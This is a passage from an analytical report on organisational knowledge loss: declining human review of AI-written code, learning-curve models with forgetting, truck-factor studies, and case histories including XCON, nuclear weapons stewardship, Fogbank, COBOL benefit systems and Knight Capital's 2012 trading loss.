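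Much of this fall comes from changes getting longer. The detailed figures that Bodkin and colleagues publish imply that the average number of comments on a reviewed change fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to 1.1 in June 2026, whether or not the change carried traces of AI. Over the same period, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it. A reviewer who writes one comment per change will write fewer comments per line as changes get longer, without giving each change less attention.

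Still, a reviewer who spends the same time on 770 lines as she used to spend on 370 will miss more. In total, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments a month as before, while the amount of code in the changes they reviewed grew nearly fivefold. The later sample covers more than twice as many projects, which accounts for part of both increases. If longer changes need more checking, the oversight gap in these projects may well have grown.

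#### Why comments are a weak measure of understanding

Comments do have some connection with understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite a study by Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in which reviewers said that understanding a change was their main difficulty, and one by McIntosh and colleagues (2014), in which participation in review predicted how many defects software had after release. But the number of comments can fall for several reasons that have nothing to do with lost understanding:

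- A reviewer may understand a change completely and have nothing to add.
- An AI reviewer may already have pointed out the small mistakes that people used to comment on.
- The line counts include files that a program generated or that someone copied from another project, and nobody reads these closely.
- Colleagues may discuss a change in a meeting or a chat, which leaves no comment on the code.

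The comment rate can also stay high when understanding is poor, since ten comments about variable names do not show that anyone has thought about the design. Comments come from the reviewer, so they do not show whether the author understands the change. When people wrote code by hand, the author nearly always did, so a careless review still left one person who could explain the change. If an agent wrote the code and the author only skimmed it, a careless review may leave nobody, even though the comment rate is the same. Bodkin and colleagues accept that neither a steady rate nor a falling one proves how well developers understand the code. They suggest using such figures to decide where to look more closely, as part of their proposal to examine developers on their own work.

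#### Accounts that submit hundreds of changes

Review declined more clearly among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in at least one quarter, which Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators and analyse separately. Their share of merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%, and by June 2026 only a fifth of their changes had a human reviewer, compared with about half in early 2024. In projects that were active throughout, the review rate in June 2026 was still about 44%, so most of the fall comes from projects that joined the sample later. The researchers did not check what these accounts submit. If they mostly update version numbers, little understanding is lost, but if they write new features, there is a growing part of this public AI code that no second person has read.

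Other analyses of open-source projects give very different results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that, in open-source work generally, 79% of merged changes by people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than changes from humans. The results evidently depend a lot on which projects and agents researchers choose, so public code is a poor guide to how closely people read code inside a company.

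### A company that set out to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, obtained records from a company they do not name. It has several hundred engineers and sells an online service that businesses use to support their customers, and some of its products include AI features. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of changes they merged, with the help of AI. The researchers followed 802 developers and about 196,000 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

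In the tenth month, the company came close to doubling output, as it had ordered. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing as they used it more. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, and within months of the order, AI tools were reviewing more changes than people were. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

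The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after merging, so quality did not visibly decline. This is good evidence against the idea that software soon deteriorates badly when people read less of its code. These measures are better evidence than the comment counts because they track what happened to the software.

Even with a flat reversal rate, engineers who merge twice as many changes have twice as many bad ones to find. They also reverse a change only after someone notices a fault. The insurer's assistant could cite expired policies for months before anyone connected the complaints with a particular change. The damage in Naur's compiler case took about ten years to become obvious, and this company had been working towards its target for only ten months.

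The company had also kept the people who already knew its code. The oldest part dates from 2012, so its experienced engineers presumably learned much of the code by hand, and they may be catching problems that their successors would miss. Output grew mostly in newer codebases and barely at all in the old ones, which is a small hint that such knowledge still matters. Agents may do worse where the reasons behind the code exist only in people's memories, although old code could also be harder to change because it is tangled or has few tests.

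He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable place for AI, where engineers could use as much of it as they wanted. Its results therefore don't show what would happen at a company with weaker tests or fewer experienced staff. Researchers would have to compare teams that kept their experienced engineers with teams that lost them, as both came to rely on agents, to find out.

### Researchers who say they no longer read the code

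Some people at AI companies, describing their own work and their colleagues', report a bigger change than any of these figures show. Bodkin and colleagues quote several of them. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code, writes that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of research that models drive. He adds that they increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". An OpenAI researcher who posts under the pseudonym roon writes that there is no real choice but to have one copy of Astra, the company's model, read what another copy produced. Roon says people were still reading the code as recently as one or one and a half model generations earlier.

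Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes something similar at Anthropic as progress. In July 2026 he placed the company on the third step of his scale of AI adoption and said it was pushing towards the fourth. Bodkin and colleagues summarise the third step as one where automatic reviews and controls on what agents receive provide the safeguards, and people intervene only for exceptions.

Selsam and Cherny have different reasons to exaggerate. Selsam made his remarks in a statement about the risks of AI, where a stark description helps his case, and Cherny has a product to promote. Since a critic and an enthusiast both describe people reading less code, this is probably true of at least some teams. The number of teams and the kind of code they no longer read are unknown. It matters much less if researchers don't read the code for an experiment they will soon delete than if engineers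 don't read changes to software that serves millions of users.

Someone who does not read code may also understand it in other ways, such as designing it, testing it and asking an agent to explain it. Selsam's remark about perceiving the world is more worrying than the one about raw code, because it suggests that researchers also rely on models for those checks. A researcher who sees an experiment's results only through a model has no separate way to find out if the model has misinterpreted them.

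Only one of the statements is about what happens when something goes wrong. An Anthropic employee quoted in a 2026 company report describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The employee does not say how long the repairs took on those days or whether Claude made them.

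## Statistical studies of forgetting and staff turnover in organisations

Workers usually need fewer hours to build each ship or aircraft as they build more of them. Economists have used this pattern to estimate how fast an organisation loses what it has learned, and their estimates of the loss within a year range from almost nothing to nearly everything. Software researchers instead count the people who know each part of a program, and they find that many popular projects depend on one or two developers.

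### The learning curve with forgetting

A learning curve relates the labour needed for one unit of output to the producer's experience. In the traditional version, experience is the total number of units ever made, so it can only grow. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, introduced a version in which experience wears away:

$$K(t) = \lambda K(t-1) + q(t), \qquad L(t) = A\,K(t)^{-\beta}$$

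Here $K(t)$ is the stock of knowledge in month $t$, $q(t)$ is that month's output, and $\lambda$ is the share of the previous month's stock that survives. The organisation forgets nothing if $\lambda$ is 1. $L(t)$ is the labour per unit, $A$ is a constant, and $\beta$ measures how strongly knowledge reduces labour.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.96 and $\beta$ is 0.3. Doubling the stock cuts labour per unit by about 19%, close to the 20% that engineers long took as typical of aircraft production. After a year without production, 61% of the stock remains ($0.96^{12} \approx 0.61$), and labour per unit is about 16% higher ($0.61^{-0.3} \approx 1.16$).

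The result depends heavily on $\lambda$, as the same calculation with other values shows.

| Share of the stock that survives each month (λ) | Share left after a year without production | Labour per unit afterwards, if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | Unchanged |
| 0.96 | 61% | 16% more |
| 0.85 | 14% | 80% more |
| 0.75 | 3% | 2.8 times as much |

The equations can also describe engineers who stay but practise less. At a steady rate of work and a $\lambda$ of 0.96, the stock settles at 25 months' worth of output. If engineers hand half their work to an agent and learn nothing from that half, the stock slowly falls to half its old level. A task done by hand would then take about 7% more labour after a year and eventually 23% more. If they learn half as much from supervising a task as from doing it, the eventual rise is only 9%. Nobody has measured how much engineers learn from supervising,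 so these figures are illustrations.

An organisation may lose knowledge because workers leave, because those who stay forget, or because a routine lapses, and $\lambda$ combines all of these. An estimate of $\lambda$ therefore does not show what would happen if an employer kept its staff.

### Wartime shipyards

Argote and colleagues applied the model to American ship production in the Second World War and found that knowledge gained through production depreciated rapidly. Measuring a yard's remaining knowledge by its total past output would therefore greatly overestimate it. According to the economist Lanier Benkard, estimates of $\lambda$ from this study and a later one of service franchises were between 0.75 and 0.85. A yard with a $\lambda$ in that range would lose most of its experience in a year.

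In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) re-examined the same case using primary sources from the US National Archives and found much less forgetting, possibly none. One reason to trust his estimates more is that he could control for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar type of ship will need more hours per ship, which can look like forgetting even if the workers have forgotten nothing.

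His records were also detailed enough to examine labour turnover alongside forgetting, which is not possible with the basic equations. If forgetting was close to zero, the high turnover in wartime shipbuilding cannot have reduced the yards' productivity much.

Hours per ship are an imperfect measure of knowledge. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Thompson found that estimates of learning changed once he accounted for new equipment, and that the yards had gained some of their speed by letting quality fall. He points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012) that T. P. Wright, who published the classic evidence on falling airframe costs in 1936, was careful not to call his result a learning curve. An AI company that counts engineer-hours per update could be misled in the same way, because the hours would fall if its engineers became more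 skilled but also if they stopped checking their work.

### Lockheed's airliner

The most detailed case for forgetting concerns the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses labour figures for almost all 250 aircraft. Labour hours per aircraft fell as expected until the 112th, which took about a sixth as many as the first. They then rose, which is inconsistent with a traditional learning curve.

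Lockheed's output varied from 4 to 42 aircraft a year as the airline business boomed and slumped. When it laid people off and later expanded, it often could not get the same workers back. Its union contract made this worse, because senior workers could claim better jobs that opened and take junior workers' jobs during layoffs. One opening could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn.

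Adding forgetting to the model let Benkard explain both the fall in hours and the later rise. He estimated $\lambda$ at 0.96 a month, the same as in the illustration above, and $\beta$ at 0.63, about twice the illustration's value. With these estimates, a year without production would raise labour by about 36%, compared with 16% in the illustration.

He also tested other explanations. If Lockheed had simply kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump, hours per aircraft should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was rising again. Neither a strike in late 1977 nor the cost of changing the production rate accounted for the rise.

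Part of the rise came from a new version of the aircraft with a shorter fuselage. The same workers built it in the same plants, but only about 70% of their experience carried over, and the first one took about 25% more labour than the standard version would have. This suggests that such knowledge is partly specific to the product, so an engineer who has maintained one company's data pipeline may have a lot to learn about another's.

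Benkard says his data cannot separate turnover from individual forgetting. He thinks both are plausible, since some workers spent up to four weeks on a single assembly and so rarely repeated a given task.

#### Parts shortages and strikes

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that economists have overstated forgetting and that simpler explanations work at least as well. Two of the three had been economists at McDonnell Douglas, where they analysed the costs of another airliner, the MD-80. Clement (2011) reports in *Is forgetting a problem?* that their model adds strikes, parts shortages, and airliners grounded for maintenance, whose owners could demand parts from unfinished aircraft. The model tracked the MD-80's costs closely without including any organisational forgetting. When they applied it to the L-1011, forgetting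 played a much smaller role, although they had no Lockheed data on parts shortages and used a substitute measure.

Kleiner and colleagues also used strikes to separate workers' knowledge from the organisation's. During a strike, workers are away and may lose some skill, but managers and supervisors keep production running and stay in practice. Costs at both companies rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal, which they interpret as a little individual forgetting and no organisational forgetting.

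The strike comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The 1977 strike lasted about three months, and Benkard's estimates imply only about 8% more labour after three months without production, so a small, brief rise is roughly what his model would predict. A strike also shows the effect of a temporary absence, whereas Lockheed's layoffs removed many workers permanently.

The objection about parts shortages is more serious, because a shortage can add to the hours needed to build an aircraft regardless of what the workers remember. Benkard's 39% loss in a year is therefore best treated as a high estimate for Lockheed.

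### Turnover, disuse and the plant itself

Separating the effects of turnover from those of skill decay requires records of individual workers. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011) used such data on ambulance companies and their staff. Turnover and skill decay both contributed to forgetting, but turnover had twice the effect. This is an argument for spending more on retaining staff than on refresher training, at least in work like an ambulance crew's.

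A study of a car factory found nearly the opposite. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed almost 200,000 cars through an assembly plant that had just adopted a new production process for a redesigned model. Defects started at about 70 per car and fell by more than 80% in eight weeks. Then a second shift started, with workers who had only watched the first shift for a week. Almost from its first day, the second shift had fewer defects than the first shift.

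The knowledge was evidently more in the plant than in its workers. A fifth of the assembly stations caused over 80% of the defects, and the same stations caused trouble on every shift. Defects rose only a little when more workers were absent. Fixing a bad station helped anyone who worked there afterwards.

Software companies can also build knowledge into their systems. An engineer who learns that a system cuts off long questions can write a test that fails whenever this happens again, and the test keeps working after she leaves. A well-tested AI service with scripts for routine operations may lose much less from ordinary turnover than Lockheed did.

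However, the car plant kept the people who had set up and corrected the line, and the first shift was still there when the second one started. The new workers also ran a process that others had already improved, which is closer to operating an AI system than to diagnosing an unfamiliar fault in it. When the plant introduced new versions of the car, defects rose, even on the older versions.

Benkard suggests that forgetting matters most where work is labour-intensive, individuals do much of the learning, and turnover is high. The first two conditions fit the maintenance of AI systems fairly well. Turnover is not currently high at the average employer, though it may be in a single team.

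### How few people know a popular program

Unlike shipyards, software projects have a version history that shows who changed each file and when. Researchers can use it to estimate how many people know a program and what happens after they leave. The usual measure is the truck factor.

In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), Avelino, Passos and colleagues used version histories to identify each file's main authors. They then removed developers one at a time, starting with whoever had authored the most files, until more than half of the files had no author left. The truck factor was the number of developers removed. Of 133 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 65% had a truck factor of one or two.

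Most of the developers surveyed agreed that the method had found their projects' main authors, but only about half agreed that losing those people would cause trouble. The loss may matter less if a program is finished and needs little work, or if someone who has written no part of a file knows it well from reviewing it.

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects*, examined 1,932 popular projects and found that 16% had at some point lost all the developers in their truck factor. Of these, 41% survived because new main developers took over.

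Two in five projects recovered, which is evidence against the strongest form of Naur's view, that a program dies with its team. Most did not recover, which is evidence that the loss matters. However, the developers may have left because a project was no longer worth maintaining, in which case their departure did not cause its death. Popular projects can also attract volunteers, who can read all the code before they decide to help. The insurer's document feed is private, so nobody will volunteer to maintain it, but the insurer can pay someone to take over and has a stronger reason to keep it running than a volunteer would.

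### Losses at Chrome and Avaya

Rigby, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, studied two large projects with many paid developers: Google's Chrome browser and a project at Avaya, a telecommunications company. They counted the source files left without a knowledgeable owner when developers departed, and analysed these losses the way banks analyse financial risk, by considering both the average loss and how large the loss could be in a rare bad quarter.

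Both projects had periods when they lost more than three times the expected amount, and simulations based on their histories produced losses of more than five times the expected amount. A manager who plans for a typical year's departures would be badly unprepared for such a period.

Rigby and colleagues also found that simple truck-factor estimates exaggerate the danger. A truck factor is based on the most damaging set of people who could leave, and actual departures rarely involve exactly that set. A project with a truck factor of two can therefore lose dozens of developers without serious harm, provided the two critical ones don't both leave.

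They tried to find successors for abandoned files by looking at who had worked on related code. Their method recommended the right person between 34% and 48% of the time, and having successors reduced the expected loss by up to 15%. The benefit is modest, but it takes little effort because the successors already work there and know the neighbouring code. These figures don't measure how long successors took to understand the files or whether they made more mistakes in them.

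### The chance that nobody is left

Spreading knowledge among several engineers greatly reduces the chance of losing it if they leave independently of one another. Suppose each engineer at the insurer has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. A component that only one engineer knows then has a 20% chance of being orphaned, meaning that nobody who knows it remains. If three engineers know the component, all three must leave for it to be orphaned, and the chance is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%.

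With 500 components, the insurer could expect to lose all knowledge of 100 in the first case and 4 in the second. But this protection weakens over time if the engineers never teach anyone. Over three years each has about a 49% chance of leaving, so the chance that all three leave is nearly 12%. Unless an employer replaces the people who know a component as they leave, that component's truck factor falls each year, even while the average looks fine.

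Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if departures are independent, and they often aren't. A layoff can remove a whole team in one day. A competitor may hire a manager who then recruits her former colleagues, or one resignation may leave the remaining staff with so much extra work that they resign too.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the insurer closes the whole team. To keep each engineer's total risk of leaving at 20%, her chance of leaving in a year without a closure must be about 16%. The chance of losing all three engineers in a year is then about 5.4%, nearly seven times the earlier figure, even though no engineer has become more likely to leave.

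Adding people to the team barely helps when a closure could remove them all. A fourth engineer would reduce the risk of them all leaving independently from 0.8% to 0.16%, but the total risk, including closure, would fall only from 5.4% to 5.1%. It would be better for one of the four to work in a different department, or for the insurer to keep a contract with a former employee. The risk depends on what could remove everyone who knows a component at once, as well as on how many people know it.

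Correlated departures would explain the large losses at Chrome and Avaya, but so could the departure of a few people who each knew a great deal.

### Components that nobody ever knew

If an AI wrote a component and no person ever studied it, the component is orphaned from the first day, whoever stays or leaves. Retention bonuses cannot preserve knowledge of it, and departing engineers have none to hand over. In the forgetting model, human knowledge of the component starts at zero and grows only if somebody reads, tests or repairs it.

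Current measures could easily miss this. Avelino and colleagues infer who knows a file from who changed it, which was reasonable in 2016, when the person who submitted code had usually written it. If three engineers now submit an agent's changes under their own names without studying them, the same method will count all three as knowledgeable when none of them are. A company's truck factor, measured this way, could improve while its engineers understand less of the code.

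In some respects, code written by an agent poses less of a problem than code whose human author has left. A person who leaves takes her unrecorded reasons with her, whereas an agent may have left a log of its instructions and steps. An engineer can also ask another agent to explain the code, and may need only an hour to learn a routine component. Some of the agent's choices may have had no reason beyond satisfying the request, so there are no further reasons to recover for them.

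Nobody can ask the author which requirement a strange piece of code was meant to satisfy, as a new engineer would ask a colleague. If the log is missing and the request was vague, an engineer has to work out the requirement from how the component behaves. It is sensible for a company to do this before the component matters, rather than during an incident.

### Abandoned models

Many companies build on models and libraries that other people publish, and those people can leave too. The truck-factor studies apply almost directly to machine-learning libraries, because a library is ordinary code with a version history. They apply less directly to a published model, because its main content is a file of weights, which nobody edits line by line, and the repository often lacks the data or the code that produced it.

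Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2024) studied more than 380,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, in *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*. They estimated how well each model is maintained from its record of changes and other attributes. Such records are a useful start, but inactivity is weaker evidence of poor maintenance for a model than for a program. A model's weights may work for years without changes, and someone who improves a model may publish the result as a new one, leaving no record of the work on the old page.

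The 41% survival rate probably does not apply to models. A volunteer who takes over an abandoned program has all of its code, but one who takes over a model may not have its training data. Without that data, she can still test the model, add a filter, or train it further on new examples. She cannot repeat the original training with a bad source removed, because she cannot know exactly what the sources were. In that respect, an abandoned model can be harder to repair than an abandoned program, however skilled the successor is.

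In another respect less is lost, because even the developers could not explain most of the weights. The loss is limited to what they knew about the data, the failed attempts, and the faults they noticed but did not write down. Suppose the insurer's assistant uses an abandoned model that handles dates badly. The insurer's engineer can discover the fault by testing, but she may never find out that it came from one set of badly scanned documents, even if the developers knew.

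## Case histories of technologies that lost the people who built them

Historians, auditors and regulators have described a few technologies whose owners had to maintain or rebuild them after the original experts left. Their accounts include details that turnover statistics leave out, such as what the remaining staff tried and what it cost. But people rarely write case histories of systems that change hands without trouble, so the cases are better evidence of how losing experts can do harm than of how often it does.

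### Expert systems in the 1980s

The closest precedent within AI is the expert system, a program that applies rules its developers collected from human specialists. One of the best known was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn a customer's requirements into a full specification for a VAX computer. DEC had already failed to write a conventional program for the job. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*.

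After seven years, XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year (Soloway 1987, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*). That is about 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language and began writing a successor in it.

DEC was investing heavily in XCON at the time, so the size and structure of the rule base are a likelier cause of this difficulty than missing staff. Anyone at DEC could read a rule, but reading one rule does not show how it will interact with thousands of others. If DEC had lost its maintainers, XCON would presumably have gone out of date within months, because it would have had no rules for new products.

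Many other companies did stop maintaining their expert systems. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced what had become of the early commercial systems. Most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Because Gill counted survivors as well as failures, his study is less biased towards disasters than the other cases here.

Many of these systems had short lives for reasons other than poor technical or economic performance. Gill found that the most important causes seemed to be managerial: users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. Losing developers was therefore one cause among several, and the causes probably overlapped. Developers have good reason to leave a project their employer no longer cares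 about, so their departure can be partly a result of the system's decline.

Abandoning an expert system is also less dangerous than continuing to use one that nobody can maintain, because the owner can go back to doing the work some other way. This report is about the second case, which Gill's figures for disuse do not include.

### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

Governments cannot easily stop maintaining their nuclear weapons, and since the early 1990s most nuclear powers have maintained them without test explosions. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that designing these weapons depends on tacit knowledge. They argue that if design stopped and no new generation of designers learned from the last, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A country that wanted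 them again would have to reinvent much of the technology instead of copying it.

Some of the evidence in the study reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) comes from the first atomic bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems of designing it. Less than three years later, the Los Alamos laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Many of them worked on practical problems that the physicists had underestimated, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

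MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said the programs were only approximations and that it took experience to know when to trust them. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of a weapon's actual explosive yield. New designers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee had tried to put what designers know into a classified textbook but gave up.

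The history of later bomb programmes is a better test, because some of them began with detailed information about a bomb that worked.

| Programme | What it had from earlier programmes | Start | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed diagram and description of the American bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs | 1945 | 1949 |
| Britain | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory | 1947 | 1952 |
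| France | No design that anyone is known to have copied | About 1955 | 1960 |
| China | Some data on implosion that Soviet advisers had shredded but left legible | About 1955 | 1964 |

Even the British, several of whom had played central roles at Los Alamos, took longer than the Americans to build the bomb. Nobody on the British team had worked on every part of it, and none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. They could not stop their explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, and eventually filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

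These dates exaggerate the difficulty of design, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and also that the designers they interviewed had a reason to emphasise judgement, since many wanted nuclear testing to continue. But designers who favoured a test ban agreed that tacit knowledge was important. The first tests of all the overseas programmes seem to have succeeded, which is harder to reconcile with their argument. Documents and hard work were enough to rebuild the missing skill, though it took several years and very large staffs.

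MacKenzie and Spinardi heavily qualify the word "uninvention". Anyone trying to build a nuclear bomb again would know it was possible, could buy much of the equipment, and could hire people with related skills from the nuclear power industry. A crude weapon might also need much less expertise than a modern one. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction because it would slow a return to nuclear weapons but not prevent it.

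#### What maintenance has preserved

The United States' supply of experienced nuclear weapon designers was already shrinking when it stopped nuclear testing in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees estimated that there were about 80 good designers at the peak around 1976 and about 50 in the late 1980s. In 2005 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, told Slate (*When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*) that everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus. Most of them were already eligible to retire.

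The government responded with a programme called stockpile stewardship, which paid for supercomputers that simulate nuclear tests and for experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* credits these facilities with improving the laboratories' grasp of the underlying physics and helping them recruit and train new scientists. Senior managers at the laboratories argue that the weapons' reliability ultimately depends on these scientists' judgement, and that stewardship develops and tests this judgement as nuclear tests once did, but others dispute this.

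Maintenance uses different skills from design. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) describes scientists worrying about whether a new epoxy will stop an old nuclear weapon from working, and having to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had been left in filing cabinets. They may understand the physics better than their predecessors did but have less feel for what happens when a design changes. *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, a research paper by a US Air Force officer (Buffett, 2013), concludes that the Livermore laboratory's working environment and record-keeping did not do enough to pass on tacit knowledge. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devotes a magazine issue to how it preserves and teaches such knowledge, so the laboratories now at least take the problem seriously.

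Nobody can say with confidence how much nuclear weapon design skill the United States has lost, because the clearest way to find out would be to design and explode a new weapon. An earlier pause in testing suggests how a loss could go unnoticed. During a three-year moratorium that began in 1958, designers came to rely on and trust their computer programs more. One interviewee told MacKenzie and Spinardi that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". An AI company whose junior engineers rely on a coding agent's explanations could have the same problem, but it can check those explanations against the running system at any time.

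### A material that nobody could remake

Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to extend the warhead's life, which required new Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says this was difficult because the NNSA had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost everyone with expertise in producing it had retired or left. The original production facilities were gone too, except for a small pilot plant.

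The NNSA recognised the danger from the start and made a sensible plan. It would build a new facility early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an easier substitute material. The agency carried out each part badly:

- The new facility opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. Its schedule had been unrealistic, a dispute over safety rules held it up, and the warhead's programme manager had no authority over its construction.
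- The pilot plant lost its funding after 2003 because the agency moved the money to other weapons. Work resumed in 2004 but did not go as far as planned.
- The agency dropped the substitute because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. The Navy also preferred a material with a record of successful nuclear tests.

In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort at the laboratories and factories failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Only $22 million went to solving the production problem, while $23 million went to work on the substitute and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready during the wait.

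Los Alamos reported in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009 that the old process had left an impurity in the material and that Fogbank needed this impurity to work properly. The new workers' material was worse for the purpose because modern purification removed the impurity. The original workers had not known that it was needed either.

This is the kind of knowledge Collins describes when he says experts have habits whose importance they do not notice. The retired workers could not have named the impurity if asked which ingredients mattered. They might still have helped by noticing that the purification was different or by insisting that the new plant copy the old one exactly. Better records of the old ingredients would also have helped, because an exact copy can preserve knowledge that nobody is aware of. AI companies have an advantage because they can keep an old model and its software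 unchanged at little cost. They can be less sure of training an equally good model again if they have since cleaned the data in a way that seemed harmless.

People disagree about how much to blame the loss of staff. The journal article on Fogbank, as reported in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret*, describes the loss of nearly all the agency's institutional knowledge of the material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the GAO report as evidence that poor planning and management mattered at least as much. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the agency only had to give some priority to restarting production. Both groups were opposing people who used the episode to argue for new warheads or factories, so they had a reason to play down the lost expertise.

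Both explanations seem right. The agency would not have had to relearn the process if it had kept the people and the plant working, but with good management it might have relearned it in time. GAO notes that the facility opened a year late, which almost exactly matches the programme's one-year delay, so management probably accounts for much of that delay.

### Old benefit systems in a sudden crisis

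In spring 2020, millions of Americans lost their jobs within weeks and applied for unemployment benefits. Many states processed their claims with programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959 that few young programmers learn. Payments arrived late, and in April the governor of New Jersey asked for volunteers who knew COBOL. Newspapers took this as proof that states could no longer repair their own software.

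In *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, the economist Michael Navarrete found that unemployment claimants in states with COBOL systems had more administrative difficulties and longer delays than claimants elsewhere. Credit and debit card spending also fell by 2.8 percentage points more in those states, a difference he attributes to the old systems. The harm therefore reached businesses as well as claimants.

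Comparing states gives much better evidence than one governor's appeal, because every state faced the same national crisis. But the comparison measures the effect of having an old system, not of having too few people who understand it. COBOL states may also have had older hardware, fewer staff to handle claims, or less money for administration. Navarrete's method controls for differences between states that stay the same over time, but not for weaknesses that only matter when claims suddenly rise. A study of the effect of missing programmers would have to compare COBOL states that had kept experienced maintainers with those that had not.

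New Jersey's case is doubtful evidence of lost knowledge. The historian Mar Hicks argues in *Built to Last* (2020) that the state's COBOL programs kept working and that the trouble came from the website where people filed claims, which ran on much newer Java software. On this account, the state mainly lacked capacity, and a COBOL expert would have had little to fix.

States also had to change their rules within weeks, because Congress added $600 a week to benefits and extended them to self-employed people. Even a system that had run reliably for decades needed new code. Such a system resembles Naur's dead program, which works until someone needs to change it. The states eventually made the changes, but the delay caused serious hardship for people who could not wait for their money.

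### A repair that made things worse

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. In a 2013 order against the firm, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described both the fault and the attempt to repair it.

Knight's order-routing software still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the code that signalled when Power Peg had bought or sold enough shares, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 engineers wrote a new function for a New York Stock Exchange programme and activated it with a flag once used for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code. Nobody checked the work, because Knight had no written rule that required it.

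When the market opened, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. The system made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Staff could see that something was wrong but not where the fault was. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old code was still on those servers, so they began running Power Peg too.

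Restoring an old version is usually a safe first step, and the insurer in the earlier example could do it without understanding its fault. Restoring the old version failed at Knight because the orders still carried the flag, which had a different function in the old code. An engineer who remembered Power Peg might have seen the danger or objected earlier to reusing the flag.

The SEC, however, blamed inadequate controls and procedures, and did not find that the people who understood Power Peg had left. A second technician could have found the missing installation by comparing the servers. Before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm also had no adequate plan for incidents, such as a rule to disconnect from the market before investigating. Any of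 these measures could have prevented or limited the loss, even if nobody remembered how the nine-year-old function worked.

Lost understanding plausibly contributed to Knight's faulty trading, but the evidence for poor procedure is much stronger. The two are connected, because procedures are most valuable where staff do not remember everything. Knight soon stopped the trading, but investors had to rescue the company within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year. The technical repair was relatively easy, but expertise could not undo the financial damage.

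### Twitter after the staff cuts

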